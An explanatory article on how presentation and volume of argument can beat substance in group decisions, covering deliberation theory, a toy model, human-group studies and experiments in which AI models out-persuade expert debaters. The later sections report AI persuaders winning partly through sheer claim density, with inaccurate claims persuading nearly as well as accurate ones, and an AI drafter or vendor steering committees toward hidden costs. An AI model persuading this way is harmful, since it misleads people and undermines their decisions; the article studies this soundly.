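# Rhetorical Dominance in AI-Assisted Group Decisions and the Procedures Meant to Prevent It

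## What it means for persuasion to beat substance

Juries, company boards, grant panels and citizens' assemblies deliberate, meaning that their members exchange reasons before deciding. This exchange should show which option is best, but sometimes it favors the option with the best advocate. Rhetorical dominance means winning a group's decision through presentation or sheer volume of argument when the substance would not have won it.

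Substance is the claims, evidence and reasoning that bear on whether a proposal is good. Presentation is everything about a proposal that can change while its substance stays fixed, such as wording, length, confidence and layout. Suppose a hospital committee must choose among five plans to shorten waits in the emergency department. The number of extra nurses a plan needs and its results at the last hospital that tried it are substance. A crisp summary page, an assured tone and eleven appendices are presentation, though anything in the appendices that bears on waiting times is substance.

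People worried that persuasion could beat substance long before computers existed. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this worry more serious because they can argue fluently for any option at almost no cost and are starting to take part in group decisions.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process and deceives them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, gives a fuller definition. An AI's output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases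 and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion aims at the same changes but supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

They add that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Most experiments on AI persuasion record only how much opinions changed, so they don't show how the AI changed them.

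Rhetorical dominance can occur without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. The result is bad even though the persuasion was sound, because a fact was missing. A committee is in much the same position when an able advocate gives only true and relevant reasons for one plan, and nobody in the room explains the equally good reasons for the rival plan well.

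Volume makes this harder to judge because listeners need time to inspect reasons. It can be measured by throughput, which is how much text a persuader produces in a given time, and by claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, in a conversation. In the largest experiment that Simon describes, models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive. A committee member who can check three claims in a morning won't check sixty, and so many claims may well work as presentation, by suggesting that the speaker must know the subject.

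### Five places for an AI in a group decision

An AI system can influence a group from several positions, and each gives it a different hold on the outcome.

- **Adviser to one member.** The system talks privately with one person, who carries the result into the room. The others may never learn which of their colleague's arguments came from it.
- **Participant.** It offers proposals and arguments in the shared discussion, as the human members do.
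- **Facilitator.** It manages the discussion by summarising, prompting and proposing next steps, without a vote. Its influence lies in what the summaries leave out and whom it prompts next.
- **Drafter.** It writes the joint text that the group then amends or adopts. Members who agree on the gist may let through a wording that none of them would have proposed.
- **Judge.** It scores or chooses among the proposals, a job that a person or a panel can also do. In this position the AI is the audience for rhetoric, and the worry is that style sways it.

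One system may hold several of these positions at once, for instance when the same chatbot advises three committee members and then drafts the minutes. Steering is any shift in a group's decision that one participant, facilitator or tool causes, whether or not anyone intended it. A facilitator whose summaries always open with the cheapest plan may steer the committee without meaning to. Steering can also push a group towards the better option, so evidence of steering is not enough to show rhetorical dominance.

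### The fixed-substance test

Good speakers often have good cases, so the eloquent side can keep winning without persuasion having beaten substance. A test therefore has to hold the substance fixed, change the presentation or the speaker, and see whether the decision changes. An experimenter might give the hospital plan to several panels as its author wrote it, and give comparable panels the same plan, with the same figures, in flatter prose. Or the experimenter might keep every word and change only the name on the cover. If the two sets of panels decide differently by more than chance would produce, the substance cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

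If panels decide differently when only the presentation differs, then presentation mattered, but to tell which panels got it wrong, the experimenter needs a standard for the right decision based on substance alone. Puzzles with known solutions provide one, as do forecasts once the event has happened. A hospital plan usually doesn't, so the next best standard is probably the judgment of experts who have had plenty of time to study the plainest version.

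The test is also hard to apply to the volume of argument, because adding arguments usually adds substance. Ten reasons for a plan may make a better case than two. A fair test has to pad the same two reasons or repeat them in different words, then check whether the panel gives them more weight.

### The better argument, and who gets to make it

The test rests on an ideal that political philosophers associate with Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German theorist of public reason. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) wrote that the structure of rational discourse can ensure that "the unforced force of the better argument" alone determines whether participants say yes or no. He considered four features most important: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no external or internal coercion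 influences their answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* contrasts this kind of talk with what Habermas called strategic action, in which one party works on another's desires and fears to get what it wants. The entry also stresses that the four conditions are counterfactual. Real discussions rarely meet them, and no one can ever prove that a discussion has. People may still regard an outcome as reasonable as long as scrutiny uncovers no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument or manipulation. The fixed-substance test is one way to carry out that scrutiny.

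Notice what the conditions leave out. An equal opportunity to speak is not an equal ability to speak well. A senior surgeon and a porter can both sit on the hospital committee, take the same number of turns, say what they sincerely think and feel no pressure, and the surgeon's weaker argument may still carry the day. (A language model with instructions to argue an assigned side fails the third condition outright, whatever one thinks about whether such systems can mean anything.)

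In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders conceded that opposing deliberation seems irrational, but based her case against it on that gap. She argued that some citizens are better than others at putting their case in terms that listeners recognise as reasonable, and that they tend to be the people who already have education and standing. A rule that everyone must offer reasoned argument therefore gives those people extra influence, even though it looks neutral. She proposed testimony instead, in which people state their own experience in their own way and the others are obliged to listen.

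Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, reach a similar conclusion by examining language. People's words, bodies and clothes signal their rank in a discussion, even when everyone has the same right to talk. Listeners also have limited attention. They tune out people who repeat themselves and certain words spoken in certain ways, so they never assess much of the substance.

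The problem is usually called internal exclusion, a term from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006). *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) recounts her distinction between external exclusion, which keeps people out of the room, and internal exclusion, in which unspoken expectations about proper speech lower the value of what people in the room say. Enlightenment writers had mostly treated rhetoric as trickery, and Kant defined it as an art of deceiving through beautiful illusion. Young had three replies. First, calm, dispassionate speech is often itself a rhetorical move that presents self-interest as neutrality. Second, attempts to pick out a neutral style tend to exclude people who speak in another idiom, mostly people from groups with little power. Third, rhetoric can help a discussion because a speaker trying to reach a particular audience has to attend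 to what that audience needs and cares about.

Young also valued storytelling. According to Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Storytelling*, a page from an Evergreen State College course, she held that narrative reveals the particular experiences of people in a given social position, the sources of their values, and how they see society from that position. A nurse who angrily tells the hospital committee about patients who spent a night in a corridor gives it evidence that may not be in any spreadsheet.

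This counts less against the fixed-substance test than it first seems to. The nurse's story contains claims that bear on the decision, so it is substance, whatever the idiom. According to Chambers, Young's own advice was to resist judging how cogent a claim is by the way someone says it. The test checks for that mistake, whether a panel marks the nurse down for her anger or marks the surgeon up for his polish.

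The objection is partly right. Anger and confidence are presentation by definition, but they are often clues to substance, because people who know a subject tend to sound surer about it and people who have seen something terrible tend to sound upset. Listeners are sensible to use these clues as long as they are reliable. When a language model can produce confidence or indignation for either side on request, the clues become very weak evidence, but listeners may well keep trusting them. However, any procedure that strips away presentation will probably remove some information too, and may remove more from some speakers than from others.

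### Five proposals and one bonus

A toy model illustrates how a steady advantage in presentation affects a group's decisions. Five authors submit one proposal each. The merit of each proposal is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of proposals have merit between −1 and 1. The judge perceives merit exactly, except that the first author's proposal always looks better than it is by a fixed bonus *b*. The judge picks whichever proposal looks best.

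If the favoured author's proposal has merit *x*, it looks like *x* + *b*, and it wins when all four rivals fall below that. Each rival does so with probability Φ(*x* + *b*), where Φ is the share of the bell curve lying below a given point. Averaging over every possible *x*, with φ for the height of the curve, gives

P(favoured author wins) = ∫ φ(*x*) Φ(*x* + *b*)⁴ d*x*.

With no bonus this comes to one fifth, as it should. Numerical integration gives the other rows below. The last column assumes that the favoured author's proposals also harm the group by one standard deviation, which the judge cannot see.

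| Bonus, in standard deviations | Favoured author wins | Winner's mean merit | Mean value to the group with the hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 49% | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.57 | −0.21 |

A bonus of one standard deviation raises the favoured author's share of wins by 29 percentage points (pp, the unit for differences between percentages or between scores on a 0 to 100 scale). The winner's mean merit drops by only about 13%, because the bonus changes the result only when the best rival is ahead by less than one standard deviation. The two are then close in merit, so little is lost by choosing the favoured author. The bonus overturns 29% of all decisions, and each overturned decision loses about half a standard deviation of merit on average.

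So control over outcomes can shift a lot while average quality barely changes. With the half-size bonus, the favoured author gains 13 pp and the group loses about 3% of the winner's merit, which no committee would notice from how its decisions turned out. A committee would do better to compare the favoured author's winning proposals with everyone else's. Under the one-standard-deviation bonus, the favoured author's winning proposals have a mean merit of 0.66, compared with 1.34 for the others.

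Suppose instead that every author draws a random bonus for each decision, from a bell curve as wide as the one for merit. Each author still wins 20% of the time, but the winner's mean merit falls to 0.82, lower than when only one author has a constant bonus of one standard deviation. That constant bonus reduces quality less but gives one author more control over the decisions, and it is the closer analogy for a single AI system that advises or drafts for thousands of committees.

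The constant bonus does little harm only if the favoured author wants what the group wants. Suppose the author is a software vendor whose plans for a hospital quietly tie it to the vendor's product. The group now loses 0.45 instead of 0.15 from a one-standard-deviation bonus, because the bonus also makes it choose plans with this hidden drawback more often. With a two-standard-deviation bonus, the group does about as badly as if it had chosen at random.

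The exact figures should not carry much weight, because real judges misperceive merit in many other ways and the advantage from eloquence varies. But with real judges too, the effect of eloquence probably depends on the size of the bonus relative to the spread in merit. Finalists on a shortlist usually differ less in merit than the original applicants did. If they differ half as much, a bonus of one standard deviation in merit among the applicants becomes two among the finalists, and the finalist who has it wins 79% of the time.

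Procedural safeguards act on different parts of this model. Blind review hides authors' identities from those judging their proposals or arguments, which removes whatever part of the bonus comes from the name. Restatement rewrites every proposal into the same neutral format before anyone judges it. This targets the part that comes from style, though Young would ask whose style the neutral format is. Limits on how much each side may say target volume. Independent first judgments record each member's view before any advocate has spoken. Mandatory critique, also called red-team critique or devil's advocacy, requires someone, human or AI, to argue against a proposal before the group can adopt it. It most directly targets the last column of the table, since a critic who finds the vendor's lock-in clause makes a hidden cost visible to the judge.

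## Why talkative and fluent people win in human groups

The toy model gave its favoured author a bonus but left its source unspecified. In human groups, the most basic reason someone gets such a bonus is that they talk a lot.

### Speaking time

Psychologists have known for decades that the people who talk most in a small group tend to emerge as its leaders. Some went further and proposed the babble hypothesis, which holds that only the quantity of speech, not its quality, determines who emerges as leader. Many of the experiments behind it restricted what participants could say or gave them unreliable information. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) describes a test meant to be more natural. In it, 33 groups of students, 256 people in all, played a military or business simulation together and nominated leaders before and after. People who spoke more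 got more nominations, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender.

That is strong evidence that how much people say matters, but weaker evidence that the quality of what they say doesn't, because intelligence is a trait of the speaker, and intelligent people can make useless remarks.

The harder problem is reverse causation, where being seen as a leader gets a person more speaking time. Suppose a hospital committee already regards its senior surgeon as its leader. Colleagues direct their questions to him, let him finish and stop talking when he starts. He ends the meeting with the most speaking time and the most nominations for leader, but he would have won the nominations with half the speaking time. If reverse causation fully explained the link between talking and leadership, a person's standing before the meeting would predict their speaking time, and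 getting a quiet member to talk more would not raise that member's standing.

Alex Bavelas, Albert Hastorf and colleagues tried the second of these in 1965. Each man in a four-person discussion had a private pair of lights that supposedly showed whether his remarks were helping. The researchers flashed green when a quiet man spoke and red when the others did. The quiet man talked more, and the others then ranked him higher as a leader. So talking more can raise a person's standing, although the green lights may also have made the quiet man sound surer of himself.

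A more recent study with a less deceptive design, *Signaling with babble?* by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, recorded 38 teams working together over Zoom. According to LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), a summary from one researcher's university, the 198 students had to guide a team of climbers up a simulated Mount Everest. The researchers assigned roles at random and gave each member facts that nobody else had, such as the weather forecast or a climber's state of health. Members who spoke for a larger share of the time got higher leadership ratings from their teammates, who could tell fairly well how much each person had talked. After accounting for speaking time, men and women did about equally well.

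Assigning roles at random stops high-status people from choosing the role with the most to report, but it doesn't control how much anyone talks within a role, so status could still explain some of the difference. Talking also gave the team information it needed in this task. A team could learn the forecast only from the member who held it, so a team that gives credit to whoever shares the most isn't obviously making a mistake. Both this study and the 2020 one measured who was seen as a leader. A group can see someone as its leader and still reject their proposal, so showing rhetorical dominance requires other evidence.

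### Confidence and dominance

Some of that evidence comes from *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (Anderson and Kilduff, 2009). The researchers first gave 17 teams of four students 45 minutes to design an environmental non-profit or a commercial website, with a $400 prize for the best. Members with dominant personalities seemed more competent to their teammates. But a website design has no correct answer to check those impressions against, so the dominant members may actually have been more competent.

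The second study used maths problems, which have correct answers. Dominant members again seemed more competent, though their test scores did not show that they were. They stood out because they spoke up. In an interview reported by Management Issues, a business website, Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two quarters were equally competent. On 94% of the problems, the groups adopted the first answer anyone proposed.

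Some of those first answers must have been right, and accepting those was no failure. But a group that habitually takes the first answer does only as well as the person who gives it. If dominance is unrelated to skill at maths, such a group performs like its average member and wastes what its best member knows.

Listeners who trust confident people are using the confidence heuristic, the assumption that whoever sounds surest probably knows most. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to compare two fictional financial analysts who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer that analyst and to think he knew more.

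The rule works well under some conditions, such as those in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018). Pairs of participants tried to identify a target, such as a face, and both earned money if they got it right. Only one member of each pair had good evidence. That person was usually more confident and usually persuaded the other, which helped them both. Neither had anything to gain from bluffing. But two department heads who want the same budget can gain from it, and the badly informed one loses nothing by sounding confident.

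How people describe their abilities to a group can matter more than how they privately judge them. The economist Paola Sapienza and her colleagues tested three explanations for why groups choose women as leaders less often than men. According to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, the difference in how men and women describe their own abilities was by far the most important. Differences in how they judged those abilities and in how they handled conflicts between their own interests and the group's mattered less.

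### Facts that everyone already knows

A group can also go wrong when nobody is bluffing or dominating. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full information, with eight points in his favour compared with four for each rival. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose him.

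In other groups the researchers split up the information. Each member saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all of his bad ones, while one rival's bad points were divided among the members, one each. The four members together still had all the information. Most preferred that rival before the discussion, and afterward only 24% of the groups chose the best candidate, about the same as the share of individuals who had preferred him beforehand. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because a group can see which option is best only if its members pool what they know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

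Stasser and Titus later explained part of the failure with simple arithmetic. If each member who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, and *n* members know it, then the chance that it comes up at all is

P(fact comes up) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. The discussion therefore tends to favour the facts that everyone knew beforehand, and so the option those facts support.

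Suppose instead that the members differ in talkativeness, with a 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of mentioning a fact they know. A fact that all of them know still comes up 80% of the time. A fact that only one knows comes up 60% of the time if it belongs to the most talkative member and 10% if it belongs to the quietest. Unequal talking hardly affects whether common knowledge comes up, but it largely determines whose private knowledge the group hears. The porter on the hospital committee may be the only person who knows that the lift to the new ward breaks down every week.

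A talkative member can bias the substance of a group's discussion without being persuasive. This makes rhetorical dominance hard to spot afterwards, because the members can honestly report that they weighed every argument they heard.

### Good prose

Committees often judge proposals on paper, where nobody can interrupt. The cleanest experiment on written fluency is reported in *Writing matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2024). The researchers collected 30 papers from economics PhD students in New Zealand, and two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors were told not to change the content and lacked the economics training to do so. Thirty economists, who did not know about the editing, then each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version.

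This comes close to a test that holds substance fixed. Economists rated the edited versions 0.20 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. They also said they were more likely to accept the edited versions for a conference, by 8.4 percentage points from a base of about 59%.

| Effect of editing on economists' judgments | All 30 papers | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals |
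|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting for a conference | +8.4 pp | +11.1 pp | +5.8 pp |
| Expected chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 pp | +5.1 pp | +3.0 pp |
| Chance of rejecting without review | −5.1 pp | −6.0 pp | −4.2 pp |

The fall in rejections could be due to chance, and so could every figure in the last column. Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for poorly written papers. This is plausible, but the gap between the two kinds of paper could also be due to chance.

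In the toy model, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations would let one of five authors win about 25% of the time instead of 20%. That is a modest advantage for six hours of someone else's editing, and hiding the author's name would not remove it. The advantage may shrink when judges read more slowly than these economists, who spent a median of 4.5 minutes per paper. That pace is realistic for a first screening but not for a final decision. The team registered its design in advance, but Lines and Ross work for the consultancy that did the editing, and Feld sometimes freelances as an editor.

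### Is fluency a fair cue?

Feld and colleagues don't think judges should ignore the quality of the writing. Clear writing makes ideas easier for other people to use, so it is arguably part of a research paper's value. That reason for judging the writing is weaker for a hospital plan, which patients will never read.

The experiment doesn't support a second defence, that busy judges are right to treat fluency as a clue because clear writers tend to think clearly. The improvement came from editors who hadn't done the thinking. Only four of the 22 students were native English speakers, so a judge who took clumsy sentences as a sign of muddled economics would often have been marking students down for writing in a second language.

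A better version of the defence is that editing may have helped the economists judge the quality of the economics in 4.5 minutes, making their higher ratings more accurate. If so, editing should help papers with good economics and expose the flaws in those with bad economics. If readers instead reward fluency itself, editing should raise the ratings of both. Feld and colleagues divided the papers by how well written they were, not by how good the economics was, so their results don't settle this. But the average rating rose, and readers who only saw the economics more clearly would have no general reason to rate it higher.

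Evidence supports the defence that fluency was a good clue in ordinary life. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were common, workers who tailored their proposals more closely to the job were more likely to complete it successfully if hired. Employers seemed to know this. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

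Economists' standard explanation for why such a clue works goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling. Tailoring a proposal takes effort, and abler workers find it easier. Anyone could improve their chances by putting in more effort, but only abler workers find it worthwhile, so employers can infer ability from the result. This inference depends entirely on the effort, so it would fail if a machine did the tailoring for everyone.

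### Polish when AI can supply it

After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals on Freelancer.com fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken workers less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with written proposals giving employers no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Yet employers were very slightly better off, because wages fell by 5%. As in the toy model, the winners changed a great deal, but the people choosing them had little reason to notice.

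Other studies of job applications disagree about whether AI-polished letters still help applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the AI tool on the same platform raised workers' chances of a callback and improved the letters of weak writers most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models also improved weaker applicants' letters most, but the better letters brought no extra interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

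In science, the link between complex writing and publication seems to have reversed for some papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and used word patterns in the abstracts to detect AI help. Among papers from 2023 onwards, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication by June 2024 if the paper showed no signs of AI help, and a lower chance if it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

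Publication is a somewhat circular measure of quality because it depends on reviewers, and the editing experiment suggests that prose sways them. The two studies also measure different kinds of polish, since "complex" means long sentences and long words, whereas Feld's editors made papers easier to read. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found almost the opposite trend at ICLR. Easier writing had a slight advantage up to 2023, but in 2024 and 2025 a somewhat difficult, professional tone with short sentences did better. That analysis pooled papers with and without AI help, which may explain part of the conflict. The link between style and acceptance seems to have become unstable, and it may shift again if AI models do more of the reviewing. Kousha and Thelwall's *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that in many fields ChatGPT's research scores track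 length and complexity more closely than experts' scores do.

Readers in university admissions are starting to penalize AI-written essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, although the program forbade it. Essays improved after ChatGPT arrived, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. But in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. The gap shrank to 1.5 points among applicants with similar records, so AI users probably had weaker applications in other respects. Among essays of similar quality, the penalty was 2.6 points. A typical AI user submitted two or three such essays, and so lost about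 6 points relative to someone who wrote equally good ones unaided.

The program ran no detection software, so this penalty presumably came from readers' suspicions. In a separate test, admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. The officers guessed better than chance, but about a third of the essays they suspected were human work. Although it is defensible to punish applicants for breaking the rules, punishing them for sounding like a chatbot is another judgment on presentation, and it affects some people who followed the rules.

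There is less evidence on grant proposals. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues, without measurements, that polish is losing its value as a sign of competence while funders continue to reward it, so applicants will compete over surface quality. It also acknowledges that AI removes a real disadvantage for people who write badly or in a second language. But the economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI blurs the difference between strong and weak candidates under some conditions and sharpens it under others. It might sharpen the difference if, for example, people who know a subject well also get much better text out of the tool.

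Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who stop trusting prose may turn to status, such as an author's pedigree or university, which would undo much of what AI has done for outsiders. Status would have been a poor substitute on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert found that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their estimated ability.

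## How AI models out-persuade people

In human groups, people who say more tend to gain influence, and a language model can write more in a minute than most people can type in ten. The strongest evidence on how this affects persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, released the paper in June 2026 and revised it later that year after checking how long the effects lasted.

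### Four experiments with skilled opponents

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and registered its plans for each before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, all paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. People who wouldn't sign up to discuss policy with a stranger may respond differently.

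In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner, and then rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI model or a human who argued for the proposal, or to a control chat with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

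The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to people who persuade for a living. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for a top prize of £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on their performance relative to the AI. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

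| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' views, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coached debaters' lead is measured against the AI models in their own experiment, while the figure for everyone else is measured against the AI models' average across all three experiments. The uncoached debaters trailed the AI models in their own experiment by 6.0 percentage points.

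The researchers found no exceptional human persuaders hidden by these averages. The highest of their 318 estimates for individual humans, which count the coached debaters twice, was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI models in the same two experiments. The AI models were also more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

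In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. These sums are tiny, but donating cost participants money, unlike moving a mark along a scale.

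### Speed and length

The debaters in the first experiment wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI models averaged 294 words and started replying in under a second. The researchers added a constrained AI to the second experiment to test whether these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead. They adjusted the models' instructions until replies averaged close to the debaters' length, and delayed each one by about 92 seconds.

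With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0, give or take about 1.7 pp. The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 pp, or roughly 30%. A slow, terse AI was still as persuasive as well-prepared champions, and the unconstrained AI's lead over them seems to have come from how much it could write and how quickly. Conversations with the constrained AI lasted as many turns as those with the unconstrained one.

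Coaching helped the debaters much less than slowing the AI did. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They also saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

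Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. As this explanation predicts, the constraints lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood by only six or seven.

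Claim density is probably a large part of the explanation but not all of it, because one comparison doesn't fit well. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so they must have gone from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. If going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 pp, and every doubling has the same effect, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 pp. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose claims better or tied them more closely to what the listener had just said.

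An earlier experiment with GPT-4 found a similar difference in how much each side wrote. The AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). It also used more long words, which may have made it seem authoritative, and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

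All these conversations took place in writing, where AI models have the greatest advantage over people in how much they can say in a given time. In a spoken meeting, an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a person, so much of its advantage should disappear, unless it has also written the briefing papers. The experiments may also have widened the gap, because participants couldn't paste in text and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, whereas a real advocate can spend a month writing a memo before circulating it.

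### More claims or a better case

These findings don't yet establish rhetorical dominance, since the extra claims may add substance. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case. A larger number may make it more likely that one addresses something the listener cares about. The third explanation, the only one in which the number works purely as presentation, is that listeners may take it as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each claim.

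It is more troubling that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. If listeners had been weighing substance well, false claims should have persuaded them less. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They were also hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying or making things up when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

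Even careful listeners could have been persuaded by false claims. They faced 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, while also reading the rest of each message and typing replies. To someone who can't look anything up, a plausible false statistic is as good a reason as a true one, so listeners gave persuaders almost no incentive to be accurate. Suppose a hospital committee hears from two advocates, one with five solid facts and the other with five solid facts and ten shaky ones. These results suggest that the second advocate will usually do better.

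The AI's lead doesn't seem to come from sounding confident, which helps people a great deal in human groups. The AI models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences left their lead intact. Relying on facts instead of feelings didn't explain the lead either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

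The researchers point out that hearing many claims can also leave people better informed, if the claims are true and listeners can absorb them. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### The trade-off with accuracy

A year earlier, many of the same researchers had studied what makes one AI model more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate.

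The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than half a point, so keeping personal information from an AI probably won't stop it from persuading people.

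But the models were less accurate when they were told to supply more facts. The instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
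| Sending whichever draft reply a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Training on thousands of earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 pp | +4.9 pp |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 pp | −2.5 pp |

The second, third and last rows are for openly available models from Meta's Llama family. The persuasive effects in the last two rows could be due to chance.

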